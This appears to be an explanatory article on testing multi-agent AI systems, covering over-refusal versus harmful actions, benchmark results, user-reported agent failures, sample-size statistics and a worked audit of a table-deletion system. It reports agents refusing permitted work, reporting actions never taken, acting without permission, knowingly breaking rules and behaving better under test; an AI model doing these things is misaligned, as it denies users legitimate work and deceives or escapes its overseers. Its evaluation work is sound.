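*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on matched versions of the same task, including one that looks risky but is permitted and one that looks routine but is forbidden. GPT-5.5 avoided harm on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7% of the permitted ones. An "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B, with weakened safety training, completed 90.2% of the permitted tasks but avoided harm on only 66.4% of the forbidden ones. Not every failure on a permitted task was a refusal, since an agent can also fail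 through lack of skill.

Four measures cover both sides:

- **Harmful actions per run.** Count every action that causes a harm covered by the owner's tolerance. Because the tolerance is a chance per run, also record the share of runs with at least one such action.
- **Tasks completed.** Count the share of assigned tasks that the system finished, using tests of the result instead of the agents' own reports.
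- **Unnecessary escalations.** Count the questions per run about actions that the subagent had permission to take alone.
- **Good actions refused.** Count the share of permitted, safe actions that a subagent, the orchestrator or a checker turned down. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, calls a refusal justified if a policy, an approval requirement or a hazard warrants it.

Someone has to decide which actions were good, preferably without seeing what the system did. A model can do some of this grading, but it makes mistakes. *BARC-Bench* (2026), by Li, Luu and colleagues, is a benchmark of ordinary office requests that could lead to harm. Its model judge agreed with the majority of human reviewers 90% of the time. A judge like that cannot on its own measure a 1% harm rate, because its false alarms could outnumber the real harms. For outages, the service's own monitoring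 is a better source than a model judge.

### Failures that users describe

Users' complaints can suggest what else to test. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of agents handling delegated work badly. They sorted these into 23 types:

| Failure | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Running on without making progress | 15.4% |
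| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departing from the agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reporting actions it never took | 10.3% |
| Stopping before the task is done | 4.5% |
| Taking a consequential action without asking | 4.2% |
| Asking when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

An agent stuck in a loop doesn't refuse anything or ask any questions, so of the four measures, only the count of completed tasks is likely to reveal it.

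The percentages do not measure how often each failure happens. When the researchers showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users and asked which failures they had encountered, their answers barely correlated with the Reddit figures. Unprompted recall was no more reliable. Thirteen of 16 participants recognised excessive flattery or apology from a scenario, but none had mentioned it before seeing one.

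Participants thought the most serious failures, including acting without permission and giving subagents excessive powers, would also be the hardest to notice. They rated unnecessary questions as minor, at 1.9 on a five-point severity scale. An owner who adjusts the limits only in response to complaints may therefore miss the more dangerous failures, and needs to check the logs too.

### How many clean runs are enough

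If each run has a chance p of a harmful outage and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the owner needs enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. As a quick approximation, n clean runs put the rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level.

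A system can be safe enough and still fail this test. If its true rate is 0.5%, half the owner's limit, it has a 22% chance of getting through 299 runs without an outage. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. The owner could instead plan for 473 runs and allow one outage, which gives the same 95% confidence. But the owner has to choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good would make the confidence figure wrong.

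Repeated runs of one scenario provide less evidence than the same number of separate scenarios. Kaur corrects for this by applying the formula for the effective number of agents to each group of similar tests. If the owner runs 30 scenarios ten times each and the correlation within a scenario is 0.1, the 300 runs provide about as much evidence as 158 independent ones. If no outages occurred, the owner could conclude only that the outage rate is below about 1.9%.

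Collecting 299 live runs would take more than a year, so most testing has to use a copy of the company's systems. The copy should look realistic, because a clean result is weaker evidence if the models behave better when they recognise a test. The owner should also include some runs with a known fault, such as an approval program that approves everything, because clean results are weak evidence if the test doesn't detect that fault.

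### What near misses and hard cases add

A near miss is an attempted harmful action that something stopped. For example, the approval program might block an attempt to delete a live table. Near misses happen more often than outages, so the owner can use them to estimate risk earlier. Multiplying the number of wrong requests per run by the share that the checks miss gives an estimate of how many get through per run.

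This works only if the checks miss real mistakes about as often as they missed the mistakes used to test them. It also leaves out any action that bypasses the approval program. Recorded near misses can fall because the agents have improved or because the checks have become worse at detecting mistakes.

Testing deliberately hard cases finds faults faster, but the failure rate in those tests is not the rate in ordinary use. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains how to correct for this by weighting each test result by how likely the case is in normal operation. Suppose one live run in 200 involves backups for a customer in a legal dispute, and the system wrongly deletes such backups in six of 100 test runs. These cases add 6% × 0.5%, or 0.03 percentage points, to the chance of harm in a live run. If 100 tests of ordinary cases show no failures, the failure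 rate for those cases could still be as high as 3%. Testing hard cases therefore cannot replace testing ordinary ones, and it cannot cover a danger that nobody thought of.

The results from Li and colleagues need the same caution, because they kept only tasks on which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed. They gave each task to four models five times:

| Model | Tasks with no harmful action in any of five attempts |
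|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.1% |

These figures show why an owner should repeat each hard case. DeepSeek V4-Pro avoided harm at least once on 51.8% of tasks, so a single clean attempt would have been misleading for many of them. The figures don't measure how often the models cause harm in everyday work. The benchmark also counts stopping to ask as safe, so a high score doesn't show that the model did the work.

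Hard cases can also show which kind of limit is missing. On half of the tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed, it had found a rule against the action and broken it anyway. Removing an agent's permission to take the action would prevent these failures, but giving it more information would not.

### A test sequence

Testing in stages makes it easier to find which limit is wrong. Each stage should use all four measures.

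Testers can give each subagent matched requests on its own, as Yang and colleagues did, and then use the same pairs to test the orchestrator and the approval program. One request might be to drop a table that the owner has approved for deletion, and the other to drop a similar table that the owner has told the agents to keep. An agent that refuses both or deletes both has the wrong threshold or unclear instructions.

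Testers can plant an error in a chain of agents by leaving an exception out of the orchestrator's instruction, or by having a helper report that a live table is unused. The same chain also needs a run without the error, since a system that stops both times is only being timid. The number of questions agents ask is a poor warning sign. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a study of junior models that can pass work to a senior one, found that accuracy and the number of escalations both fell as confidently wrong results spread. Because an error near the top can reach every subagent, the remedy is usually a check that uses separate evidence, rather than a stricter threshold for each agent.

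In a shared-trigger test, all 20 subagents receive a low-disk warning at once. The system should free some space without exceeding the run's risk budget. If every subagent waits for another to act, the system is timid, and the orchestrator needs to assign the work. If the subagents together exceed the budget, the system is reckless, even if each one followed its own rule.

**A change of model or prompt.** The first three tests need repeating after every change, using the same cases so that the results are comparable. *Act or Escalate* (2026) found that whether a model overestimates or underestimates its own accuracy depends on both the model and the subject, so a threshold that suited the old model may be wrong for the new one. The surrounding software also matters. Yang and colleagues found that agents running GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of the risky-looking permitted tasks in Codex and 36.6%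 in OpenClaw, another agent framework, with almost no difference in safety on the forbidden tasks. Clean runs from before a change no longer count towards the 299.

| Test | Timid result | Reckless result | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents | Refuses the permitted deletion | Carries out the forbidden one | That agent's threshold, instructions or permissions |
| Planted error | Stops even when there is no error | Acts on the error | The check before the action, and the evidence it uses |
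| Shared trigger | Nobody acts, or the budget blocks routine work | Total risk exceeds the owner's limit | The shared budget, the charge per action or the assignment of work |
| New model or prompt | More questions and refusals, but no less harm | More wrong actions, often with fewer questions | Thresholds and charges set for the old version |

### An audit of the maintenance system

Suppose the maintenance system starts with these limits:

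- The subagents and the orchestrator each have an instruction to turn down any deletion that seems unusual.
- The approval program checks the remaining requests. The run has a risk budget of 1%, and each approved deletion uses 0.1%.

The owner runs the system 300 times on a copy of the company's systems. The subagents consider 1,200 deletions, four per run. Engineers who cannot see the system's decisions mark 1,176 of the deletions as good and 24, or 2%, as wrong. As before, assume that every wrong deletion that goes ahead causes an outage.

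Counting the good actions refused reveals the timid fault. Of the 1,176 good deletions, the subagents refuse 20%, the orchestrator refuses 20% of the rest, and the approval program refuses 1% of those that reach it. Only 745 go ahead. The 431 refused deletions, at $1,000 each, would have been worth about $1,400 per run.

In the single-agent tests, the subagents and the orchestrator each refuse 20% of wrong deletions and 20% of good ones, so their refusals don't separate mistakes from good deletions. The owner therefore removes both instructions and leaves the decision to the approval program, and the share of good deletions refused falls from 37% to 1%.

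More wrong deletions now reach the approval program too. To find out how many it misses, the owner plants 200 wrong deletions, and the program approves 22 of them, or 11%. Each request therefore has about a 0.22% chance of causing an outage (2% × 11%). Removing the extra caution has raised the risk for a four-request run from 0.56% to 0.88%, which is still within the owner's limit.

The reckless fault is that the budget counts each deletion as a 0.1% risk, when the risk is about 0.22%. This does no harm in ordinary runs, which have few requests. In the shared-trigger test, all 20 subagents ask to delete something, and the program approves ten deletions before the budget runs out. If 2% of these requests are wrong, as in ordinary runs, the chance of an outage is a little over 2%, twice what the owner accepts.

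Raising the charge to 0.25% would limit each run to four deletions and keep the risk within 1%. But about 37% of ordinary runs have more than four requests, so the correction would create a new timid fault.

The owner instead adds a check of the database's access log before each deletion. Together, the two checks let through five of the 200 planted mistakes (2.5%) and refuse 2% of good deletions. Each request now has about a 0.05% chance of causing an outage. The owner sets the charge at 0.125%, two and a half times the estimate, to allow for error in such small counts. The budget then covers eight deletions, and only about 1% of ordinary runs need more.

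| | Original limits | Extra caution removed | Log check and new charge added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deletions refused by agents or checks | 37% | 1% | 2% |
| Chance of an outage, four requests | 0.56% | 0.88% | 0.2% |
| Chance of an outage, shared trigger | Just over 2% | Just over 2% | 0.4% |

The figures in the last column are estimates, and the earlier runs cannot confirm them because they tested different limits. The owner therefore starts a new set of ordinary runs. If the true risk is 0.2% per run, the system has a 55% chance of completing 299 runs without an outage, compared with 7% if the risk is 0.88%. If the owner instead plans for 473 runs and allows one outage, the chance of passing with a 0.2% risk rises to 76%.
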